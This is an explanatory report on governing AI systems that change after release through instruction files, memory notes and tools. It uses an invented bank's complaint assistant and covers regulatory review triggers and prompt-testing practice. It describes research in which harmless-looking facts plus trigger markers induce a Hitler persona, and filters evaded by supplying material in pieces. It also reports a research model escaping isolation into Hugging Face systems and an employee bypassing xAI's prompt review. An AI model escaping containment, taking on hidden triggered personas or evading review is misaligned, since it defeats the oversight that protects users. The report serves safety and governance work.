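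An improved harness can also make a model worse on some cases. With its original harness, the smaller LawBench model had solved 53 cases at least once in 64 attempts. With the optimised harness, it solved seven new cases but failed every attempt at four of the original 53. A regression test could have revealed those four failures if someone had thought to run one even though the model itself had not changed.

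Better models may make some of this work unnecessary. Qiu expects careful wording and hand-made rules for selecting text to often lose value as models improve, while access to current or private information will keep its value. If that's right, the bank may edit its instructions less, but it will still have a memory store and tools to worry about.

### When text in the prompt changes conduct

The experiments so far measure ability, but the bank also needs to know how the assistant will treat people. Text in the prompt can change that too, sometimes in ways that have little to do with what the text is about.

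Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*) gave models short questions and answers containing biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written in the first person. Each fact, such as a birthplace near the German border or a taste in music, was harmless and didn't identify him by itself. The researchers then asked each model five questions about its identity and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations. Another model scored the answers to the unrelated questions for alignment from 0 to 100, with low scores indicating harmful views.

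After being given about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its average score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions it fell less, from about 91 to 74, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more resistant. No weights changed in any of these tests. A person reviewing the facts one by one would have had no reason to reject any of them.

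In a variation, Berczi and colleagues put a pair of markers around each Hitler fact and mixed in an equal number of ordinary AI assistant answers without markers. The model took on the persona nearly every time a question had the markers, and stayed much closer to normal when it didn't. A test set without the markers could therefore have missed most of the problem.

Berczi and colleagues accept that the effect is largely role-play, because the models often infer that they are meant to play a character and which one. The effect also seems to require a famous character. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change, although earlier researchers had found odd effects from fine-tuning on the same data. A few hundred notes about faulty cards are unlikely to make the bank's assistant adopt a particular persona, but the bank still needs to review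 the collection as a whole as well as each item separately.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary material. They asked a model for its position on a question, gave it something to do, and then asked again. In one set of tests, two models spent ten rounds debating moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. In another set, the models only read political books and documents, up to 80,000 words at a time, and nobody tried to persuade them. Grok 4 then changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

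Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of those choices. Stated positions tended to change early in a conversation, while choices of action kept changing as it went on, so a short test would understate how much the conversation affects what a model does.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be at a bank. The researchers chose risky requests on which the two models had disagreed at the start, and they measured the change immediately, without checking how long it lasted. When the models searched the web instead of reading long texts, the shifts in stated position were much smaller, from 1.7% to 10.8%. However, filtering out the obviously relevant parts of the input may not prevent the shift. When Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question,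 the shift did not consistently shrink, so the influence seems to come from the text as a whole.

How a text is presented also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which bad examples from one narrow area lead a model to behave badly in many others. Broad misconduct increased when the prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. The effect depended on the model and the content. For the invented bank, a record that an employee once sent a rude reply is probably safer than the same reply in a folder of examples to follow. A reviewer who looks only for offensive words would treat the two alike.

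### Whether stored text counts as learning

Some lawyers and engineers would say that a system with fixed weights hasn't changed, whatever its memory store contains. Osmond and Jego (2026) make this case in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven regulatory and policy frameworks. They object, for example, to official guidance from New South Wales that describes AI agents as adapting "continuously through learning". They argue that a standard agent's weights stay frozen, so a law that treats its use of stored text as learning may require a new certificate or impact assessment when "the system has not changed at all".

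They're right about the mechanism, and a rule that required certification whenever an agent "learned" something could force the invented bank to obtain 73,000 certificates a year. But their conclusion holds only for the model, not for the system, because a saved note can change the system's answer to an identical complaint. Whether that counts as learning is a separate question, which isn't settled in their favour either. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026) argues that in-context learning does count as learning mathematically, although experiments are needed to establish what kind.

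The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine what developers choose to store, what the software retrieves and what the system prompt tells the model to do with it. A bank that did this would review its instructions and memory store, which is most of what the table calls for. But the contents of the store keep changing after the developer has made those choices, and their proposal does not address this.

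A better argument for worrying less about stored text is that people can read it and delete it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, points out that someone can remove a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Berczi and colleagues have some evidence that changes to weights are harder to undo. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then tried to reverse the effect by filling the prompt with normal answers from an AI assistant. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two rounds of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five.

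This advantage is the reason to prefer notes to overnight weight updates where either would do. It's a smaller advantage over the old retraining step, because the engineer could replace a faulty classifier with the previous version without finding out what was wrong with its weights. To correct the assistant by deleting a note, someone first has to notice the problem and work out which of thousands of notes caused it. By then the assistant may have written other notes based on the first, which is one way stored notes can produce behavioural drift. The bank could restore all the notes to an earlier version, but only if it had kept a copy, and it would lose every useful note written since then.

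### The last-mover advantage

Every route in the table except the developer's own updates changes the system after the developer has finished its safety work. Developers usually give a model its general abilities first, then train it to refuse harmful requests and behave well, and then test the result. Safety training is therefore the last change before release, a position that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that keep learning, calls the last-mover advantage. Coming last lets safety training correct what earlier training got wrong. If nothing changes the model after that, the model people use is also the one that passed the tests.

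The advantage was never complete, since a user's prompt always came after the safety training, but the prompt's effect ended with the conversation. With a memory store, that effect can carry over into later conversations. At the invented bank, the developer's safety training comes first, followed by the instruction file, the tools, and then ongoing notes about individual complaints. On most days, the last person to influence the assistant's behaviour is a customer who has complained and doesn't know that the complaint has this effect.

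Tests before release therefore become less informative. Evaluators can put a new model through thousands of situations, but normally without months of accumulated notes. The bank's assistant will have about 36,500 notes after half a year. Evaluators could invent that many, but they would find it much harder to imitate how real notes build on one another, for example when a note in March leads to a refund in April, which leads to another note in May. The essay suggests testing copies of the system at intervals after release, and acknowledges that this would be expensive.

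Filtering the training data also becomes less useful, because a system that keeps learning may later read dangerous technical material that its developer left out of training. Another filter could examine what the system reads after release, but someone could try to get around it by supplying the material in pieces that each looked harmless, as each fact about Hitler did.

Safety training would be more directly exposed to change if a model's weights kept updating, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else. Oxford AIGI gives the example of a coding assistant that updates its weights according to what satisfies its users. People who argue with a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even though no one has attacked it. When Oxford AIGI described this kind of learning in January 2026, the leading models did not use it at scale.

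How much of the advantage disappears depends on the kind of memory. The essay's main concern is updates that are unbounded, so the system can move any distance from the version people tested, and opaque, so nobody can read what it has learned. It expresses cautious optimism that tests before release will remain good enough for systems whose memory is limited in size and written in plain language. Readable notes also have some safety benefits, because they give a monitor a record of what the system has retained. A system that learns quickly might also let developers correct a mistake soon after they see it, instead of waiting for the next version.

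The invented bank could use its own memory store in this way and recover some of the last-mover advantage. It would need a check that runs after the assistant writes a note and before the note affects a customer.

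## Deciding which changes need a new review

The invented bank cannot have people check every change to its complaint assistant, so it has to choose which ones they check. A review trigger is a rule that determines which changes require a new assessment before they take effect. In 2018 the bank didn't need to write one, because each retraining was already an occasion for review. Lawmakers, regulators and AI companies have since written several review triggers. Many depend on a change to the model, so a bank that edits only text may never meet their conditions.

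### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger can depend on which part of the system changed, how much computation the change used, whether the system's intended purpose changed, whether its measured behaviour changed, or how much time has passed since the last review. Suppose staff at the example bank make three edits to the instruction file in one week. The first corrects a spelling mistake in the greeting. The second tells the assistant to believe customers who report a double charge. The third tells it to say whether a customer could afford a larger overdraft.

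| Trigger | Spelling correction | Believing reports of double charges | Advice on overdrafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part changed (any edit to the file) | Review | Review | Review |
| Computation used in training | No review | No review | No review |
| Purpose changed | No review | No review | Review, if someone notices |
| Behaviour moved | No review | Review, if the tests include false reports | Review, if the tests include overdraft questions |
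| Time passed | At the next fixed date | At the next fixed date | At the next fixed date |

A rule based on which part of the system changed is the easiest to enforce, because software can compare two files and find any difference. But it would require a review for a spelling correction as well as for a new line of business, and the bank would have to do 260 reviews a year. If the rule covers only the weights, none of the three edits needs a review.

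A threshold on training computation is a reasonable way to spot a large training run. But adding a sentence to an AI system's context uses no training computation, so lowering the threshold would not help detect that change.

A purpose trigger requires a review of the overdraft advice, because nobody approved that task. Someone still has to recognise it as a new task, which would be harder if the employee had written "be helpful about money". The same trigger doesn't require a review of the edit about double charges, because handling complaints was always the assistant's purpose and would remain so even if wrong refunds on those complaints rose from 2% to 60%.

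A trigger based on measured behaviour can pick up the edit about double charges. It works the same way whether the change comes from instructions, notes, tools or weights. But the bank learns only about behaviour it has thought to test, and only if it tests enough cases to tell a real change from chance.

Reviewing on a fixed date is good for finding gradual changes because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing them first. But it is slow, so with quarterly reviews, an edit made the day after one review could affect about 90,000 complaints before the next.

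The bank would do best to combine all four methods. Software can find each edit, a person can judge whether the task is new, tests can check behaviour, and a review on a set date can catch whatever the others missed. Existing rules also combine these methods, but in very different proportions.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act bases its requirements mostly on a system's purpose. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, whose use can seriously affect people's safety or rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the example of AI that evaluates whether a person is creditworthy. Complaint handling is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the invented assistant probably falls outside these requirements until someone adds the sentence about overdrafts.

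Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. For credit, the provider makes this assessment itself. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification makes a new assessment necessary. Article 3(23) supplies the definition, which has this structure:

substantial = unforeseen **and** (compliance affected **or** purpose changed)

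A change is "unforeseen" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. The definition does not depend on weights or computation, so a single new sentence in the system's context could qualify.

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. This is a legal basis for a pre-approved change plan, a document, approved once, that lists the later changes allowed without new approval and the tests each must pass. The Act is less demanding than that definition, because the documentation must explain how the system will stay compliant but the provider chooses the tests and the limits.

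If Osmond and Jego are right that stored text is not learning, an assistant that saves notes does not "continue to learn", and the special provision would not apply. That would make little practical difference, because the general definition already excludes any change the provider foresaw. How precisely the provider must foresee a change matters more. A provider might write "the assistant will save notes about complaints and use them later" and then argue that it had foreseen all 73,000 of the year's notes. The Act requires a detailed description but sets no standard for how detailed it must be.

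Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle this. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, but those drafts cover whether a system is high-risk. A bank has to determine that before it needs to know whether an edit is substantial.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Lawmakers delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

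The same regulation clarifies a grace period that could matter a great deal for systems that change through text. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the starting date, it can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design after that date makes all the new requirements apply. The recital that explains this does not define "design", so a company with a lending assistant already in service in November 2027 would have good reason to argue that its instruction file is not part of the design, and to make all its later changes in that file.

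Even a change that clearly needs no new assessment can cause trouble for people who work with the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses users who cannot understand why the same input produces a different output after an update. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and that experience goes out of date when the system changes. At the invented bank, the employees who take over difficult complaints know roughly what the assistant will pass on to them. If a permitted edit makes it pass on fewer fraud cases, they may assume the missing cases don't exist.

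Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure. When a change is large enough to affect how someone relies on the system, that person should get a notice, whether or not the change needs fresh approval. So the bank needs two limits, a lower one for telling the complaints team and a higher one for going back to the person who approved the system. Telling everyone about every change would not solve the problem, since nobody would read 260 notices a year, and stopping updates would leave the system out of date.

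### Who becomes the provider

A modification can also change who is legally responsible. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies someone else's, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a smaller bank buys a finished complaint assistant and adds the sentence about overdrafts. If the assistant now evaluates creditworthiness, the smaller bank becomes its provider. Once the requirements apply, the bank will have to assess the system, document it and monitor it in use.

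The seller is then no longer the provider of that system, but it normally has to cooperate and share the information the new provider needs. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes an exception for an original provider that expressly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Most sellers will presumably rule this out in their terms. The smaller bank would then have to assess a system without seeing how the seller built it.

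The bank in the original invented example differs because it built its own assistant on a rented model. It is probably already the assistant's provider, so the new sentence would increase its duties without changing its status.

Responsibility for the underlying model depends on computation. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if

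*C*_mod > ⅓ *C*_orig

where *C*_orig is the computation that trained the original model and *C*_mod is the computation that the modification used. Suppose the bank fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights, which its developer trained with 10²⁵ operations. The bank uses 12,000 complaints of about 300 tokens (short pieces of text) each, and runs through them three times. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so

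*C*_mod ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × (12,000 × 300 × 3) ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁸

The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, half a million times higher. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that some techniques substantially change a model's behaviour with almost no computation. For example, knowledge editing changes specific facts stored in the weights, and activation steering adjusts the numbers the model computes as it runs.

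The objection is correct, but the threshold makes sense for its own purpose. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document how the model was trained, and a bank that fine-tuned it for an afternoon couldn't do that. The one-third rule spares thousands of small companies a duty they couldn't meet, but it shouldn't also be used to decide when to test a system again.

### Change plans for medical devices

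The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed kind of pre-approved change plan. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission. A plan for software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays might allow retraining on images from more hospitals, as long as the software finds at least as many cases as before.

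The FDA asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, in enough detail for someone to test it.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria and release it.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of making all of them.

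Ferrario and Hatherley describe an earlier outline that had equivalents of the list of changes and the protocol, but not the impact assessment. The impact assessment is the most useful part for a system like the complaint assistant, because it requires someone to consider the changes together before making any of them.

It is less clear how well the plans work in practice. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of both older and current FDA submissions, which found that manufacturers persistently left out technical details needed to judge a model's reliability and how it has changed. If outsiders can't tell what a plan permits, they can't easily judge whether it limits anything.

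The medical plans also developed around retraining. When the bank edits an instruction file, it has no retraining procedure to describe, but it can list its edits, choose tests and estimate the combined effect. The FDA has to accept a manufacturer's plan before the device reaches patients, whereas the bank would be approving its own plan.

### Rules for bank models and autonomous weapons

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking US banks to validate a model before using it, to validate material changes, and to review each model at least once a year, whether or not it had changed. As far as possible, people who had not built the model were to do the validation.

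But a bank had to decide for itself which changes were material and what counted as a model. The 2011 definition covered methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. The invented bank's old classifier fits that definition well because it calculates a probability for each category. An assistant that writes letters fits less well, even though its mistakes cause more trouble than the classifier's. The guidance was written long before language models, so any bank needs to check it against later revisions before relying on it.

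The US defence department went much further in its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Any change to a weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning, requires new testing and evaluation, whatever the size or purpose of the change. The tests must show that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

This is the right default for a weapon, since a mistake can kill people and its designers can stop it from learning in the field. If the same rule applied to the complaint assistant, and saved notes counted as part of its state, it would require 200 rounds of testing a day. The bank would either ignore the rule or switch off the memory store. Switching it off may be sensible for a system that does something dangerous, but it is excessive when the memory is used for things like remembering that a customer prefers phone calls.

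### What AI companies treat as grounds for reassessment

Developers of general models have written their own review triggers, mostly for extreme risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI documents its assessment of each covered model in a model report. For models under the EU's rules, it commits to reassessing the risk and then updating the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations within OpenAI's own systems, and a serious incident.

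OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have changed.

The examples do not include a customer's instruction file. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers set the margin above that bound by asking what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, since the model's absolute limit is becoming too hard to find. Either approach might cover a customer who builds a better hacking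 tool, but neither applies to a bank that starts paying the wrong refunds.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a different kind of trigger. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, a model goes through three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. OpenAI tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

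| Move | What changes | Checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The model leaves isolation and can reach the internet, internal messages and source code | Tests of its conduct and of how easily people can monitor it, including replays of past coding work |
| From staff use to release | Many more users, some of whom will try to make it do harm | Further safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testers |

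These reviews depend on what the model can reach and who can use it, so a move would require one even if the weights stayed the same. The equivalent for the complaint assistant would be a review whenever the bank connects a tool or lets the assistant deal with a new group of customers.

They also restore several functions of the old retraining step, including a pause, a version to test and someone who can reject the change. How independent that person is depends on the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations, senior management can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. These details may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in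 August that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI has proposed moving review even earlier, to before a model is finished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and scoring. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation.

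Other developers have scheduled reviews by the calendar to catch small improvements that accumulate. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective computation, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic chose months because it had no better way to measure what those improvements added. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective computation and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the reasoning is still useful. Reviewing at fixed intervals is a crude but workable substitute when nobody can measure the combined effect of many small changes.

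### A change plan for the invented bank

The invented bank couldn't use any of these rules to decide which of next week's edits to review, so it writes its own pre-approved change plan. The head of complaints, who used to sign off each new classifier, approves the plan once. The plan applies to a recorded version of the assistant that answers complaints and can pay refunds of up to £200. A refund is wrong if the bank's written policy doesn't allow it.

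| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Correct spelling, reword replies, update phone numbers and opening hours, add examples to an existing complaint category, lower the refund cap |
| Tests before each change | Wrong refunds on no more than 1% of test complaints. The share of complaints passed to staff no more than one percentage point below that of the version in use |
| Changes that need fresh approval | A new task, a new tool, a higher refund cap, a new kind of stored note, a new version of the model, any change that fails a test |
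| Record of each change | Old text, new text, the employee who made the change, the test results |
| If wrong refunds exceed 1% in use | Restore the previous version and tell the head of complaints |

At 1,000 complaints a day, a limit of 1% allows ten wrong refunds a day. If each were for £200, the bank would lose £2,000 a day, or £730,000 a year. Setting the limit requires a named person, the head of complaints, to decide whether that loss is acceptable, which the bank might have preferred to avoid. The head of complaints may decide that it is too much, or that it is acceptable because staff made as many mistakes before.

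The plan sets only the kinds of note the assistant may save, not the individual notes, because the assistant writes about 200 a day. The memory store will need separate controls. For ordinary edits, the plan replaces three weeks of review with an automatic test, so the head of complaints can focus on new tasks and tools.

### How permitted changes add up

Suppose the approved version passes 30% of complaints to staff. An employee then makes the replies more confident, and the share falls by 0.8 percentage points, which the plan allows because the limit is one point per edit. The next edit adds examples of complaints that the assistant resolved alone, and the share falls by another 0.8 points. After twenty such edits, about a month's work, the assistant passes on only 14%. Every edit was of a permitted kind and passed its test, but nobody has approved an assistant that passes on less than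 half as many complaints as the original version.

The fault lies in comparing each version with the one before. If *b*₀ is the approved share, *b*ₙ is the share after *n* edits and each edit may change it by at most *δ*, then the plan guarantees only that

|*b*ₙ − *b*₀| ≤ *nδ*

With a limit of one point, thirty edits could take the share from 30% to zero in six weeks. The bank can fix this by also comparing every version with the approved one:

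|*b*ₙ − *b*₀| ≤ Δ

If Δ is three points, the fourth edit needs fresh approval, because four drops of 0.8 points add up to 3.2. To measure this total, the bank has to keep the approved version and its test results, even after later versions replace it.

The limit on wrong refunds doesn't have this fault, since it stays at 1% however many edits there are, but it doesn't count valid claims that the assistant refuses. An edit that makes the assistant more suspicious will reduce wrong refunds and pass the test easily, even though more customers with valid claims get nothing. Over a year of such edits, the measured rate of wrong refunds would keep falling while the service got worse. The plan therefore needs a second limit, on valid claims refused.

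Some accumulated changes would not show up in any of these figures. An employee might make the following edits, one a month, and describe each as rewording:

1. Ask whether the problem has left the customer short of money, so that the reply can be sympathetic.
2. Mention the bank's overdraft to customers who are short of money.
3. Ask those customers about their income and regular bills, to save time later.
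4. Tell them whether a larger overdraft looks affordable.

By the end, the assistant is evaluating creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The regression test can't reveal this because it contains only complaints, which the assistant still handles well. The head of complaints would probably have recognised a new task if the last edit had come alone, but after the other three it looks like a small addition to something the assistant already does.

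A review on a fixed schedule is the best protection here. Once a quarter, the head of complaints should compare the whole instruction file with the approved one and decide whether to approve the difference as if someone had proposed it all at once. The approved version then becomes the standard for the next comparison. The assistant can still change a lot over several years, but a person will have seen each stage. The FDA's impact assessment is meant to deal with the same problem in advance, which works for a manufacturer with a handful of planned changes but much less well for a bank that can't predict its next 260 edits.

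The plan also depends on someone labelling each edit correctly. An employee who wants a change to take effect today has a reason to call it rewording, especially if approval is slow. Some of the engineers whom Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed avoided retraining by adding rules and filters around their models, and the bank's staff could similarly avoid review by mislabelling edits. The bank can reduce the temptation by answering requests for approval within a day or two. It can also have someone outside the team reread a random sample of the permitted edits each month and identify what each one lets the assistant do that it couldn't do before.

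## Reviewing changes to instructions and tools

The hypothetical bank's change plan sends most edits to an automatic test instead of the head of complaints, so a lot depends on the test and the routine around it. Programmers developed such a routine for code long ago, and it suits an instruction file well because that is also text that people edit and a computer uses. Tools need extra care, since a new one can give the assistant abilities that no earlier test covered.

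### One edit from draft to release

Suppose the bank's customers are annoyed that the assistant asks so many questions before it refunds a double charge. An employee drafts two examples for the instruction file, each showing a customer who reports a double charge and gets the money back at once. The plan permits new examples in an existing complaint category, so the edit goes through these steps:

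1. The employee saves the file as version 141 in version-control software, which keeps every past version with its author and date. The entry also records the model version and the tool settings, because the same text can have a different effect with another model.
2. The employee writes down a reason and a prediction: customers with genuine double charges will face fewer questions, and nothing else will change.
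3. A colleague reads the whole file, including the old lines, and looks for instructions that now contradict each other. The software blocks any version that only its author has approved.
4. The bank runs the old and new versions on its 1,000 regression cases. Wrong refunds rise from five to eight, within the plan's limit of ten. But the colleague has also written 12 complaints about double charges that never happened. The old version refunds none of them and the new one refunds seven. The employee rewrites the examples so that the assistant checks the transaction record first, and the next draft refunds none.
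5. For a week, the new version answers 5% of complaints, about 350 in all.
6. Staff compare its refunds, refusals and referrals to staff with those of the old version.
7. If the new version has done no worse, the bank uses it for every complaint. Otherwise it restores version 140.

The first draft would have passed a review that used only the regression cases. False reports of double charges make up about one complaint in 200, so 1,000 cases contain only five of them, and three extra refunds barely change the total. In full use, the same fault would have led the bank to issue about three wrong refunds a day. The colleague caught it by asking what the edit might break.

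Much of this is standard advice. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends running the full set of tests on every saved change and blocking the release if any fail. It also recommends shadow testing, in which a new version receives copies of real requests but customers never see its answers. The bank would have to disconnect the refund tool first, or the shadow version would issue real refunds. *Agent Testing & Evaluations*, an online guide, suggests releasing a new version to 5% of users first. During that week, the new version needs its own copy of the memory store, because any notes it saved in the shared one would also affect the other 95% of customers.

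AWS also advises teams to rehearse rolling back prompts, tools and models, and treats an untested rollback as a sign of an immature process. If version 141 of the instructions adds directions to use a new tool, restoring version 140 alone could leave the assistant with a tool that its instructions don't cover. The bank should save the instructions, tool settings and model version as one set and restore them together.

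Step 4 also requires a definition of "worse". A regression test for ordinary code can compare outputs exactly, but the assistant may word the same refusal differently on two runs. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, treats the definition of a regression in such systems as an open problem. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) has a workable approach that ignores the wording and looks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal. The bank can check whether the assistant paid, how much, and whether it should have passed the complaint to a person.

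### How developers handle instructions in practice

Many developers skip most of these steps. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects on GitHub. Developers attach a message to each set of changes they save, but only 204 of the 931 messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Only 62 messages, under 7% of the total, gave any detail.

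Usable tests were also scarce. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to run the old and new prompts from 101 projects that had documented their prompt changes, but only seven had suitable test cases or example inputs. They also confirmed 15 edits that made a prompt contradict itself. One developer cut the length of each piece of generated code from 400 lines to 150, but left a closing line asking for the next 400 lines. Another edit added "Keep it short!" to a prompt that requested chapters that were "not short." Fifteen of 1,262 edits is about 1%, which would mean three contradictions a year at the invented bank. The true rate may be higher, because a language model chose which edits the researchers checked by hand.

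*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in 439 agent applications and 39 frameworks, the toolkits used to build agents. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Tools and similar components accounted for 30% of tests in the frameworks and 40% in the applications. Developers mostly tested the parts that behave predictably. All of this evidence comes from open-source projects, so it may understate how much banks test, since researchers can't see banks' private tests.

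People keep editing these files after writing them. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files for coding agents and found that developers had changed 59% to 67% of them more than once, depending on the agent. For two of the three agents, edits typically came about a day apart. Daily edits over a long period are much less common. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that only 6% of the files it examined had ten or more saved changes.

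The files also tend to grow. The median edit to files for Claude Code, one of the three agents, added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for all three. At that rate, the bank's 260 edits would add nearly 15,000 words a year and remove fewer than 4,000. A file growing that fast would soon be too long for a colleague to read properly, so the second reviewer should look for lines to delete as well as lines to question.

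Good records make later investigation possible. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) used version histories to match 10,763 changes written by coding agents with the instructions in force at the time. In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) plan to study whether some kinds of instruction edits are followed by better code than others, but they have not yet reported results.

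### The Grok incidents

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can go wrong when people or software can get around a company's review process. xAI publicly failed to control Grok's prompt three times in 2025. In February, Grok briefly ignored sources saying that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. According to Aggregoctt's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, an engineering lead at xAI blamed a rogue employee's instruction, which the company removed after users noticed.

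At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person responsible had circumvented xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name that person (Neowin, *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*) or explain how the change had gone unnoticed at first (heise online, *Manipulation of the system prompt*).

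xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, IT-Online reports. Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler", an episode covered in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

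This time xAI blamed its own software. According to its statement, copied on the website *Groks instructies*, an update on the night of 7 July changed code upstream of the bot, and that code then added discarded instructions to the prompt. The underlying model did not change. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off the account's replies.

xAI's engineers experimented with the added text and identified three lines as the main cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of a post in its response, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A reviewer might well have approved those two, but in a thread that already contained hate speech, reflecting the tone meant joining in.

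There may have been another cause. TechYes' *Grok 4 x ai elon musk live demo* reports that on the Sunday before the posts, xAI had itself edited the prompt to say that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. In its statement, xAI blames only the discarded lines, so it is unclear how much the Sunday edit contributed.

xAI said that it normally tests each new model alone and then together with Grok's prompt and tools. It did not say who had approved the July update or whether the update had gone through those tests. Afterwards it deleted the added text, simulated the threads that had triggered the offensive replies, and introduced more monitoring and more checks before release.

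In May xAI promised to control employees' edits to the prompt, but in July the text got in through other code. The bank has the same weakness if it reviews only its instruction file. It should also have software compare all the standing text that reaches the model with the approved version, and stop a release if they differ. Trying the change on 5% of replies first would also have limited the damage, though xAI has not said whether it did this.

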